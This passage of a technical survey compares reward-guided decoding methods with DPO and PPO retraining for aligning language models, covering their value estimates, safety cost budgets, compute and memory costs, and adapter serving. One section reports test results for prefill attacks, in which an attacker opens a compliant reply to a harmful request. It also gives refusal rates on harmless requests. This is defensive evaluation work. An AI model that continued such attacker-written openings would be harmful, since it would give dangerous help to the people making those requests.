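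Take a reply made up of a prefix p, a next token v and a continuation c. Its base probability is π_ref(p|x) · π_ref(v|x,p) · π_ref(c|x,p,v). The target probability of v after p is the total probability of all replies that start with p and v, divided by the total for all replies that start with p. The factors π_ref(p|x) and Z(x) cancel, which leaves

π*(v|x,p) ∝ π_ref(v|x,p) · Σ_c π_ref(c|x,p,v) · exp(r(x,pvc)/β).

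The sum is the average of exp(r/β) over the continuations that the base model would write. If we call this average exp(V/β), then

V(x,pv) = β · log E[exp(r/β)],

and taking logarithms gives

log π*(v|x,p) = log π_ref(v|x,p) + V(x,pv)/β + a constant.

This is the ARGS rule with w = 1/β and V in place of r. For a finished reply, V equals r because there is nothing left to average.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the highest value that reward minus the KL penalty can reach is β · log E[exp(r/β)], taken over whole replies. In the three-reply example with β = 1, this optimum is log 2.79, or 1.03, as before. The V of a prefix is therefore the best trade-off between reward and divergence available from that point on.

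Suppose "You can" leads half the time to a dose, with a reward of 0, and half the time to "You can ask a pharmacist", with a reward of 2. "You should" always leads to general advice, with a reward of 1. Both have an average reward of 1. But with β = 1, V is 1.43 for "You can", because guidance at later steps can still favour the better ending. With β = 0.1, V is 1.93, close to the best outcome, and with β = 10 it is 1.05, close to the average. For large β, V exceeds the average reward by roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β.

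Nobody can compute V exactly, since the sum runs over every possible continuation, and a reward model trained on whole replies isn't trained to estimate it. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such training leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined. The loss depends only on the final score, so if we treat that score as a sum of contributions from each token, any way of dividing it among the tokens fits the data equally well. In the extreme case, every prefix scores zero until the last token, so guidance can change only that token.

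The theorem describes what the training permits, and a real network may learn something much better. A reward model that has learned to score "ask a pharmacist" highly will probably respond to the phrase in an unfinished reply too. Rashid and colleagues tested this by having two people pick the more promising summary in each of 40 pairs, some of them cut short. The reward model's choices matched theirs on 80 per cent of complete pairs, but on only 50, 43 and 50 per cent of pairs cut to a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. The results for shortened pairs are no better than guessing, though there were only about ten pairs at each length.

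In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of partial replies to 50 HH-RLHF prompts correlated with the final scores, and that the correlation rose steadily as the replies grew. Some rise is inevitable, since a longer prefix contains more of the finished text. Prefix scores are evidently not arbitrary in practice, but they are least reliable at the start of a reply, when most of the text is still undecided.

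### Training a model to score prefixes

One remedy is to train the reward model on unfinished text. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 small on rated texts to predict a text's final rating at every token. Because the model is trained with squared error, its prediction tends towards the average rating of the training texts that share a prefix. The model reads only from left to right, so at each step it can reuse its earlier calculations and process only the newest token.

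Rashid and colleagues' own method, PARGS, uses preference pairs. It cuts both replies to the same length i and assumes that the start of the preferred reply is also the better start:

loss = −log σ(r(x, first i tokens of y_w) − r(x, first i tokens of y_l)).

With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores reflects how often replies starting with the first are preferred to replies starting with the second. Decoding with these scores doesn't reproduce the target distribution for whole replies. Rashid and colleagues show that each next-token probability is proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF solutions, one for prefixes of length i and one for prefixes one token shorter. They accept this mismatch in exchange for a method that is feasible to run.

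The assumption that a good reply has a good start can also mislead. A follow-up paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), gives an example, adapted here to the chatbot. Suppose the best reply and two poor ones all begin "You can", a middling reply begins "You should", and labellers preferred the best reply to the middling one but the middling one to both poor ones. Replies beginning "You can" have then won only one comparison in three, so PARGS scores "You can" 0.69 below "You should" and guides the chatbot away from the best reply.

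Controlled decoding, a method from Mudgal and colleagues, learns from the base model's own continuations instead. The base model completes many prefixes, an ordinary reward model scores the completed replies, and a second network, the value function, learns to predict those scores from the prefixes. The reward model scores only finished text, which solves the problem of judging fragments. However, the value function learns the average reward, so it would rate "You can" and "You should" equally in the example above, where the exact V separates them. The value function also depends on the base model that wrote the continuations, so a new base model requires new samples and a new value function.

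### Scoring every next token at once

All these methods run the scoring model separately for each of the k candidates. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid this by building the reward model as a language model π_r. The reward of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under π_r:

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Training on preference pairs gives preferred replies the higher totals. The loss is the DPO loss with the base model's probabilities left out. One pass through π_r then covers the whole vocabulary, and the guided probability of a token v after a prefix p is

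π(v|x,p) ∝ π_ref(v|x,p) · π_r(v|x,p)^(1/β).

If π_r gives "can", "should" and "must" probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, then with β = 1 the guided probabilities are 0.45, 0.49 and 0.06. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the probability of "should" to 0.74.

Xu and colleagues prove that a reward of this form can express any preferences that an ordinary reward model can. Subtracting log Σ_z exp(r(x,z)) from any reward r, where z runs over all replies to the prompt x, turns the rewards into log-probabilities without changing any comparison between replies. But the theorem concerns whole replies, and the rule for single tokens is still an approximation. With β = 1, the probability that π_r gives a token depends on the rewards of all its possible completions, whether or not the base model would write them, while the exact V weights each completion by its base probability.

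GenARM matches DPO in Xu and colleagues' tests, which is not very surprising given how similar their losses are. GenARM still trains a language model on preference data, but this reward model can be much smaller than the model that generates the replies. For example, a 7-billion-parameter reward model can guide a 70-billion-parameter base model.

FaRMA, the method in Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper, also scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, but it values a prefix by its best possible completion. Training alternates between two losses. One is the usual loss on complete preference pairs. The other is

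½ · [V(prefix) − max_v V(prefix + v)]²,

which pulls the value of each prefix towards the value of its best extension. If this holds at every step, the value of the best complete reply carries back to its first token. When writing a summary, ARGS called the language model about 60 times and the reward model 597 times on average. FaRMA called each of them 53 times.

Rashid and colleagues argue for their rule, FaRMA, with an example of two openings. After the first, the base model writes the best reply, worth 6, half the time and a terrible one, worth −6, the other half. The second always leads to a reply worth 4. Controlled decoding values the openings at 0 and 4, so it prefers the second, while FaRMA values them at 6 and 4 and prefers the first. They conclude that the value of a prefix shouldn't depend on the base model at all.

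That conclusion doesn't fit the shared objective, which penalises every move away from the base model. The exact V of the risky opening is 5.3 with β = 1 and 3.0 with β = 5, so the better choice changes when β is about 3. FaRMA's rule is correct as the penalty approaches zero, and controlled decoding's is correct as it grows without bound. FaRMA's maximum also includes completions the base model would almost never write, and the reward model is least reliable on those.

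### Scoring whole replies and blocks

Best-of-N avoids the prefix problem. The base model writes N complete replies, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the base model gives the pharmacist reply 20 per cent of the time, a batch of four samples will include it 59 per cent of the time, and a batch of ten 89 per cent. The method is much weaker for rare replies, since a reply that the model writes once in a thousand attempts turns up in only 6 per cent of batches of 64. A larger N also gives the reward model more chances to mistakenly score a bad reply highest.

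Blockwise methods select more often, sampling several candidates for the next block of tokens, keeping the one with the highest score and continuing from there. Suppose a reply is good only if all three of its blocks are good, and each sampled block is good one time in ten. Only one complete reply in a thousand is then good, and best-of-30 finds one about 3 per cent of the time. Sampling 30 candidates for each block generates the same amount of text and succeeds 88 per cent of the time, but only if the reward model scores a good block highest whenever one appears. The prefix problem therefore returns in a milder form, since a block gives the reward model more text to score than a single token does.

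Quamar and colleagues argue for sampling more candidates for the early blocks. Their method, AdaSearch, might sample 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates for four successive blocks, where a uniform search would sample 3 for each. The scores of sampled blocks varied most at the start of a reply, and their variance had fallen by more than 75 per cent by the fourth block. They take this to mean that the base model is least certain at the start, so extra samples there offer a wider choice. Some of the early variance may also be noise from a reward model scoring short fragments, which extra samples would not reduce.

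AdaSearch usually did better than best-of-30 with the same budget. GPT-4.1 compared each method's replies with the unguided model's, and the table shows how often the guided reply won.

| Model | HH-RLHF: AdaSearch | HH-RLHF: best-of-30 | School mathematics: AdaSearch | School mathematics: best-of-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 69% | 77% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 77% | 77% | 54% |
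| DeepSeek-7B | 77% | 76% | 42% | 29% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77% | 71% | 19% | 22% |

A version that drew most of its samples in the last blocks generally did worse than one that spread them evenly, which supports the emphasis on openings. Quamar and colleagues also report that small models with AdaSearch beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF at least 70 per cent of the time. However, an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO training already beat the large model 71 per cent of the time without any guidance, so this result is weaker evidence for AdaSearch than it appears.

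### Comparisons with DPO and PPO

Rashid and colleagues' two papers give the most detailed comparisons with retraining. A separate reward model, not used for guidance, scored the replies. Scores are comparable only within a row, and a dash means the papers don't report that combination.

| Task and base model | Unguided | ARGS | Controlled decoding | PARGS | FaRMA | Best-of-10 | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
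| Summaries, GPT2-large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 0.32 | 2.36 | – | 2.20 | 0.81 | 2.41 |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −1.42 | −0.97 | −1.08 | −0.88 | – | 0.17 | −0.79 | – |
| General requests, Zephyr-7B | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.21 | – | 1.15 | −0.57 | – |
| Summaries, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 2.05 | – | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.63 | 1.80 | – | 1.73 | 1.92 |

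The best token-by-token method in each row scores about as high as retraining, or higher. Most of the standard errors are close to 0.2, so FaRMA, DPO and PPO are roughly tied on the Llama summaries. CARDS, which samples one segment at a time and retries until the reward passes a threshold, scored 1.73 on those summaries and 1.92 on the Pythia dialogues.

DPO may have been a weak baseline in some of these tests. On Zephyr it scored below the unguided model it started from, which suggests a poor training run. On the Llama-2 dialogues, GPT-4's judgements favoured DPO more clearly than the reward scores did. PARGS beat DPO on 27 per cent of prompts, tied on 14 per cent and lost the rest. Best-of-10, the crudest method in the table, scored far above every other method on two of the three tasks where it was tried.

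### Guidance with a limit on harm

A single reward score hides the balance between being helpful and being safe. Chittepu and colleagues separate the two with a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. They then maximise reward minus the KL penalty on condition that the average cost stays within a budget. Their method, LARA, turns the condition into a price m on harm (they write it as λ) and guides decoding with

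r(x,y) − m · c(x,y).

As m, the weight on harm, rises, the average cost under the optimal distribution falls or stays the same. A simple search can therefore find the smallest m that keeps the average cost within a set limit. Chittepu and colleagues ran this search on 20 sampled replies to each of 2,000 prompts. With best-of-20 on Llama-3.2-3B, the average cost was −3.50 when m was 0. Meeting a limit of −4 required an m of 0.6, −4.25 required 1.7, and −4.5 required 17.4. No value of m could meet a limit of −5, because the base model didn't produce enough safe replies to choose from.

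The price is exactly justified only for methods that sample whole replies. Token-by-token methods don't compute the exact V, so for them it is a reasonable setting with no guarantee. The budget also limits only the average cost. A health service's chatbot could meet it while occasionally giving a very dangerous answer, as long as its other replies were safe enough to compensate.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested other groups' guidance methods, and their results are much less favourable to token-by-token guidance. On 1,024 prompts from a safety dataset, reward and cost models rated replies guided by ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding as less helpful but more harmless than the unguided model's. Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any decoding method. It was comparable to SafeDPO, a DPO variant with a safety condition, but Safe-RLHF did better than both. GPT-4o-mini's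 judgements of the replies produced broadly the same order.

Controlled decoding did best of the token-by-token methods in Chittepu and colleagues' test, which used GPT-4o-mini's ratings, but it came last among the guided methods in every row of Rashid and colleagues' results. The two groups used different variants of it, and Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own code for theirs. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the variant, the task and who runs the test. The advantage of choosing among whole replies is more consistent across the two groups' results.

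### Replies the base model rarely writes

Reward guidance cannot produce a reply that the base model could never give, and LARA's impossible budget is one example of this limit. ARGS has a stricter limit because it considers only the k most likely tokens. Lin and Zhang (2026) point out in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* that, in practice, searching the base model's output will rarely find good replies if they are rare in that output.

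The KL penalty makes this limit partly deliberate. Retraining has the same target but can get further in practice. PPO samples from the model as it changes, so a reply that was rare at the start can become common. DPO can learn from replies that another model or a person wrote.

Lin and Zhang try to get past the limit without retraining. Their method, GGRO, watches the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

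H = −Σ_v π_ref(v|x,p) · log π_ref(v|x,p),

which is high when the model is unsure. When H passes a threshold, usually about 1.5, GGRO uses the gradient of the reward model to estimate which token in the whole vocabulary would raise the score most. It inserts that token, and the base model continues to the next uncertain point. GGRO tries this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. In the "can", "should", "must" example the entropy is only 0.83, so GGRO would leave the base model's choice alone.

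The table shows results for two instruction-tuned Llama models. In each attack, the attacker makes a harmful request and also writes the opening of a compliant reply.

| Method | Successful attacks, 8B | Successful attacks, 3B | Harmless requests refused, 8B | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 67.8% | 6.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 64.8% | 4.0% | 51.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 65.9% | 0.4% | 52.5% |
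| CARDS | 35.6% | 60.5% | 4.4% | 50.3% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 59.4% | 3.6% | 54.0% |

On the 8B model, GGRO resisted the attacks best and refused fewer harmless requests than the unguided model. On the 3B model, which Lin and Zhang paired with a weaker reward model, no method helped much. When they replaced the gradient's suggestions with ordinary samples from the 8B model, the attacks' success rate rose from 26 to 38 per cent, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by only about one point. The gradient seems to help most when the model has to move away from a response that an attacker has steered it towards. It does little to help the model find correct answers, many of which it could already produce.

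A developer can also guide a model that has already had preference training. Quamar and colleagues applied AdaSearch to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO, and on HH-RLHF the guided replies beat the same model's unguided ones 73 per cent of the time. For a version with only supervised fine-tuning, the guided replies won 77 per cent of the time, so guidance helped the DPO model almost as much.

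## What each method costs in computing time, memory and data

Retraining and weight editing do most of their work before the first reply. Reward-guided decoding needs less preparation if a good reward model already exists, but it adds work to every token. Which method is cheapest therefore depends on how much text the model will write:

total cost = preparation + number of replies × cost per reply.

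*HyperAlign* (2026), a paper on image generators, compares the total time different methods need for 1,000 prompts, including training. Its own method took 8.83 hours, 8 of them for training. Two rival methods, which need no training but optimise every image during generation, took 66 and 83 hours. For 50 prompts, the rivals would have taken only about 3 and 4 hours, less than HyperAlign's training time alone.

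Preparation also includes collecting data and searching for good settings. Memory is mainly a limit, since a method can't run if it needs more than the available GPUs have.

### Data and memory

DPO, reward models and alignment vectors all need preference pairs, so reward-guided decoding saves no data unless a suitable reward model already exists. If an annotator takes ten seconds to compare two replies, 60,000 comparisons take about 167 hours, and the 500 pairs used for ProFS take less than an hour and a half.

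Shahriar and colleagues avoided human labelling by having Claude write about 115,000 answers. GPT-4o and o3-mini rated 50 expert answers per domain for correctness, with averages between 8.6 and 9.7 out of ten. Shahriar and colleagues still advise against using the answers without expert validation, so a health service would have to pay clinicians to check them.

Training takes much more memory than running a model. With two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 GB. Training all its weights with Adam, the usual optimiser, typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB. DPO's frozen base model adds 14 GB unless the developer has stored its probabilities in advance. The A100, the GPU in most of these studies, has at most 80 GB. LoRA stays within this limit by training only pairs of thin matrices.

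Fully training a 70-billion-parameter model takes more than a terabyte of memory. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to train a 65-billion-parameter model, but they could guide one with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In a separate test, guiding a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model achieved more than 70 per cent of the improvement that DPO produced.

### MEAV's twelvefold saving

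Shahriar and colleagues calculate their twelvefold saving by comparing the 27 joint training runs with the search over 9,261 combinations of edit strengths. A training run takes about 72 hours on an A100, and testing one combination takes about a minute. The comparison leaves out the three DPO runs that produce the three alignment vectors the search needs.

| | Joint training | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|
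| Training | 27 × 72 = 1,944 hours | 3 × 72 = 216 hours |
| Search | none | 155 hours |
| Total | 1,944 hours | 371 hours |

The full ratio is about 5. It falls to about 4 if we count only the 22 combinations that the search found, because 22 joint runs would take 1,584 hours.

Few customers need all 27 combinations. Five joint runs take 360 hours, so joint training takes less time for anyone who needs five configurations or fewer. It also came much closer to its targets. A developer who wanted only one configuration could stop the search after finding it, but training the three vectors would still take as long as training three joint models.

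The result also depends heavily on the 72-hour training time, which is long for about 10,000 training questions. If a run takes t hours, joint training takes 27t hours and editing takes 3t + 155 hours, so joint training is faster when t is below about 6.5. Rashid and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by DPO in 3 hours and 43 minutes on one A100, using LoRA and a different dataset. At that speed, 27 joint runs would take 100 hours and editing would take 166.

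The search also grows much faster than the training as domains are added. With three levels and 21 strengths per domain, and the same times per run and per test, the totals would be:

| Domains | Joint training, hours | Weight editing, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 72 |
| 2 | 648 | 151 |
| 3 | 1,944 | 371 |
| 4 | 5,832 | 3,529 |
| 5 | 17,496 | 68,428 |

Trying seven strengths per domain instead of 21 would take 6 hours for three domains and raise the ratio to nearly 9, though it might miss some of the 22 combinations. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that their search takes a lot of computation and that a more strategic one would help.

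### When guidance costs more than retraining

We can estimate how much text a model must generate before guiding it takes more computation than retraining it once. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Training takes about six, because computing the gradients takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. DPO also runs the frozen base model, which brings the total to about eight.

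Suppose the health service has 60,000 preference pairs, with 300 tokens in each prompt and reply together. That is 36 million tokens, so DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model costs

8 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁸ operations.

An A100 working at about a third of its peak speed would finish in under six hours.

ARGS scores ten candidates for every token it writes. If the reward model also has 7 billion parameters and stores its calculations for the prefix, each candidate costs one token's worth of work:

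10 × 2 × (7 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10¹¹ extra operations per token.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives a break-even point of about 14 million tokens. With replies of 200 tokens, guidance uses more computation in total after 72,000 replies. An autoregressive reward model, such as GenARM's, scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, which raises the break-even point to about 144 million tokens, or 720,000 replies. A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would reach the first point after one week and the second after ten weeks.

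Smaller reward models raise the break-even point. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* uses GPT-2 small to score 20 candidates, which takes 3.4 × 10⁹ operations per token and adds less than 3 per cent to the computation needed to run a 65-billion-parameter model. The break-even point against our DPO run would then be nearly 600 million tokens. However, GPT-2 small is very weak by current standards, and a service could hardly rely on it to judge medical advice.

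Rashid and colleagues (2024) estimate that a small DeBERTa reward model adds 0.47 times the compute of running Llama-2-7B. This looks too low because their formula counts one token per candidate, while DeBERTa reads text in both directions and would normally have to reprocess the entire prefix for each candidate. They estimate that best-of-10 adds nine times the base model's compute, which gives a break-even point of about 16 million tokens, not counting any scoring.

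The estimate's biggest omission is training the reward model. At six operations per weight, training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs takes 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, three quarters as many as DPO. A service that has to train its own reward model saves only a quarter of DPO's operations, and the break-even points fall to about 4 million and 36 million tokens.

Measured training times suggest that the saving can disappear. For Rashid and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, training the reward model took 512 GPU-minutes for ARGS and 356 for FaRMA, compared with 223 for DPO training. DPO trained only LoRA matrices, which probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues trained their reward models with LoRA, which took 3.4 hours for the autoregressive type and 3.3 hours for the ordinary one.

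Guidance does better when one model has to serve many settings. Suppose the service offers all 27 of MEAV's combinations and trains three autoregressive reward models, one per domain. Each token then requires three extra passes, but the service avoids 27 DPO runs, so the break-even point rises to about 1.2 billion tokens. This assumes that mixing the three reward scores can produce all 27 combinations, which nobody has shown for these domains.

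Finding good settings also takes computing time. Xu and colleagues found that ARGS wrote gibberish on one test with its usual guidance weight of 1.5, so they searched for a value that worked and settled on 0.4. Chittepu and colleagues generated 40,000 replies to set the penalty that LARA puts on harm. The search itself was quick, and repeating it 10,000 times on resampled data took about two minutes. With 7-billion-parameter models and replies of 200 tokens, generating and scoring that many replies would take about a sixth as much computation as the DPO run. Retraining also has settings to tune, and each trial requires a training run.

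### Why operations are a poor guide to waiting time

To generate one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes an A100 about 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The GPU reads the weights only once when it scores ten candidates together, so scoring ten takes barely longer than scoring one.

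Xu and colleagues' measurements fit this. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size, ARGS took 7.74 seconds to write 128 tokens and GenARM took 7.28, although ARGS does ten times as much arithmetic in its reward model. Two methods that generate extra text before choosing were far slower. CARDS took 87 seconds, and Transfer-Q, which writes a short continuation for each candidate, took 131.

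Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper reports much larger differences between ARGS and one-pass scoring. The table gives total minutes for each test.

| Method | 100 summaries, 1B model | 50 dialogues, 2.8B model | 50 general requests, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| DPO | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| FaRMA | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| CARDS | 17 | 20 | – |
| ARGS | 32 | 26 | 48 |

Differences in software probably explain much of the disagreement between published speeds for guided decoding. Code that scores candidates one at a time, or recalculates the prefix each time, loses the benefit of reading the weights once. A higher reward threshold also slows CARDS. The published speeds therefore reflect the implementation as much as the method.

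On a busy server, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once an A100 processes more than roughly 150 tokens each time it reads the weights. Ordinary decoding reaches that point with about 150 simultaneous users. ARGS reaches it with about 15, because its reward model scores ten candidates per user. The break-even estimate is therefore more realistic for a popular public chatbot than for a researcher running one prompt at a time.

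### Overheads measured on common hardware

Few papers on methods that avoid training measure their running costs at all, according to Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. They ran a selection of these methods on the same A100s, using a standard set of conversation prompts. Some methods make replies longer or shorter, so the last column below divides each time by the number of tokens written and compares the result with the unmodified model's. These are the figures for Llama-2-7B:

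| Method | Seconds per reply | Tokens per reply | Relative time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8.6 | 324 | 1.00 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 8.5 | 300 | 1.06 |
| Instructions and worked examples (Goal) | 8.2 | 240 | 1.27 |
| Activation steering towards refusal (CAA) | 10.8 | 403 | 1.00 |
| Editing activations for truthfulness (SEA) | 10.2 | 341 | 1.12 |
| Contrasting early and late layers (DoLa) | 10.4 | 235 | 1.65 |
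| Contrasting two prompts (ROSE) | 19.3 | 356 | 2.04 |

Activation steering added no measurable time per token, and its replies took longer only because they were longer. ROSE runs the model a second time at every step with a prompt designed to elicit bad answers, then lowers the scores of tokens that this prompt makes more likely. This doubled the time per token, including for a 70-billion-parameter model.

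Si and colleagues tested neither weight editing nor reward-guided decoding. They left out weight editing because, they say, it mainly targets toxic language, though they note that an edit made in advance doesn't slow the model down. They describe the delay from reward-guided decoding as relatively minor, but they didn't measure it. ROSE is the closest substitute because it adds one pass per token, as does an autoregressive reward model the same size as the base model. FaRMA takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as long as the unguided model, which agrees fairly well with one extra pass per token. ROSE is a poor guide to memory use, however, because it uses the same weights twice and needed only about 1 GB more at its peak, while a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model would add 14 GB.

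These measurements also cast doubt on MEAV's claim to halve the cost of running the model compared with prompting. Safety instructions raised the average input from 86 to 216 tokens but added only 6 per cent to the time per token. Even Goal, which made the input ten times as long, added only 27 per cent. The GPU processes a prompt's tokens together, so each takes much less time than a token of the reply. Shahriar and colleagues may be counting input tokens, for which many providers charge, but a prompt of ordinary length is unlikely to double the running time.

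### Serving many settings at once

A retrained or edited model runs at the base model's speed, but each set of weights holds only one alignment setting. A server normally handles many requests together in a batch, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. If a hospital wants answers to include exact doses and a public helpline wants doses left out, the two need different weights, so their requests can't share a batch.

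Storing a full copy of the model for each of the 27 settings would take 378 GB. The server could instead store the base model and three vectors, and merge them whenever a customer needs a new setting. The merge takes well under a second if everything is already in GPU memory, but everyone else then has to wait or accept the new setting, and the server has to recalculate any unfinished replies. An operator can therefore adjust MEAV's strengths between batches, but not for each user within a batch.

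With guided decoding, all requests use the same base weights, and the server can apply a different guidance weight, or a different mixture of reward scores, to each request. It can also process a long shared prompt once and reuse the result for every customer.

Low-rank adapters give weight editing much of the same flexibility. For LoRA's two matrices, B and A, *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a study of 62 papers, describes two ways to serve them. The server can merge BA into the weights, with the limits just described, or leave the weights alone and calculate the change separately:

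h = Wx + BAx.

The server can multiply the second term by a strength λ that differs between requests. With three adapters, the output becomes Wx + αB₁A₁x + βB₂A₂x + γB₃A₃x, and all 27 of MEAV's combinations can run in the same batch. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has 1/64 as many numbers as the matrix, so it adds little arithmetic.

| Ways to serve 27 settings of a 7B model | Weights in memory | Different settings in one batch |
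|---|---|---|
| A merged copy for each setting | 378 GB | No |
| Base model and three rank-32 adapters | about 15 GB | Yes |
| Base model and three 7B reward models | 56 GB | Yes |

A developer who wants a small adapter has to plan for it before training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary preference training changes weights in nearly every direction, so a finished alignment vector won't usually compress into a small adapter without loss. The developer would also need to test whether an adapter works at a strength such as −1.2. Many formula edits are already low-rank. When ProFS removes ten directions, for example, the resulting change has rank ten at most. A server could run the edit as an adapter and vary its strength for each request, without any gradient training.

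Adapters can also reduce the memory that guidance needs. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the reward model as a LoRA adapter on the same 7-billion-parameter model that it guided. In principle, the two models could share one copy of the base weights, although the reward model would still need its own pass for each token.

Adapters slow a server down more than their arithmetic suggests. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), the server can combine the requests for the shared base model into one large multiplication, but each request still needs its own adapter matrices. These compete for memory with the key-value (KV) cache, where the server stores its attention calculations for the text so far. The server also can't reuse a prompt cached under one adapter for another. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) adds that the problem is worst while the model writes its replies,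 because batches are larger then and reply lengths are unpredictable.

*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of the overhead. Its system drops a request's adapter partway through the reply and lets the base model finish. It handled up to three times as many requests as vLLM, a widely used serving program, with an average relative loss of 2.9 per cent in accuracy on four tasks. That trade-off may be worthwhile for those tasks, but it would be risky for a preference about safety. If the adapter is what stops the chatbot from naming a dose, the rest of the reply has no such protection once the adapter is dropped.

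Other adapter designs need not be much slower than LoRA. *Scute* (2026) serves five types of adapter in one batch, and decoding with a mixture of four or five types took 5 to 17 per cent longer than with LoRA alone. One RTX A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory served 64 to 1,024 customers' adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model.

A server can also vary the strength of alignment by running the aligned model and its reference version together and mixing their logits. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) does this with an adapter in the model's layers. Because the method keeps both sets of logits, it needs more KV cache space and vLLM produces fewer tokens per second.

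## Changing, combining and undoing preferences after training

After training, the health service may want its chatbot to be a little less cautious, or friendly as well as cautious. It may want the same caution in a newer model, or want to remove the caution altogether. A method that handles one of these requests well can handle another poorly.

### Adjusting the strength

Retraining fixes the KL penalty β before the run starts, so trying another value takes another run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to imitate other values using only the base model and one aligned version of it. Their method, DeRa, starts from an exact result. The best model for a penalty β is

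π_β(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Changing the penalty to β/λ raises the exponential factor to the power λ. The developer doesn't need to know the reward, because this factor is proportional to π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Substituting the ratio gives

π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y|x)^λ.

Mixing the two models' log-probabilities for whole replies, with weight 1 − λ on the base model and λ on the trained model, is therefore equivalent to training with penalty β/λ. In the three-reply example, mixing the base model with the β = 1 model at λ = 2 gives exactly the same probabilities as retraining with β = 0.5.

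Scaling the probabilities to sum to one would again mean adding up every possible reply, so DeRa mixes the logits one token at a time:

next-token probabilities = softmax(λ · aligned logits + (1 − λ) · base logits).

This is only an approximation. In the exact mix, the probability of a token v after a prefix p contains a further factor,

Σ_c π_ref(c|x,p,v)^(1−λ) · π_β(c|x,p,v)^λ,

which sums over all continuations c. The factor is 1 if the two models agree about what follows v, and it moves away from 1 as they disagree. Suppose again that "You can" leads equally often to a dose (reward 0) and to a pharmacist (reward 2), while "You should" always leads to general advice (reward 1). If both openings have a base probability of 0.5, the best model for β = 1 chooses "You can" 61 per cent of the time. Retraining with β = 2 would lower this to 53 per cent, and DeRa gives 55. Retraining with β =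 0.5 would raise it to 79 per cent, but DeRa gives only 70.

To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues retrained a small summarising model at several penalties and had Google's PaLM 2 judge the summaries. DeRa's win rates were generally close to those of the retrained models, even for λ above 1. They also measured how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred, and here the gap between DeRa and the retrained models widened as λ grew. Very high values of λ damaged the text. At λ = 5, a model meant to rewrite lists of arguments as prose copied them word for word and became partly incoherent.

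DeRa doubles the time and memory needed for decoding. Scaling an alignment vector avoids this cost, since the edited model runs alone, but it matches DeRa only to first order. Suppose that training changed a token's logit by b + c/2, where b is the part proportional to the change in weights and c/2 is the first correction for curvature. DeRa adds λ(b + c/2) to the base logit, while the edited weights add λb + λ²c/2. If we ignore higher-order terms, the difference is

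λ(λ − 1)c/2.

The difference between the two methods is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where both reproduce the original models. It is −0.125c at λ = 0.5, c at λ = 2, and 1.32c at λ = −1.2, the strength at which MEAV's medical vector produced avoidance. The weight edit is therefore a fair substitute for retraining when λ is between 0 and 1, but a poor one well outside that range. When Liu and colleagues mixed the weights of Zephyr-7B instead of its logits, the method still worked but performed worse. Shahriar and colleagues question whether DeRa can produce finely graded levels of a preference, but they didn't test it.

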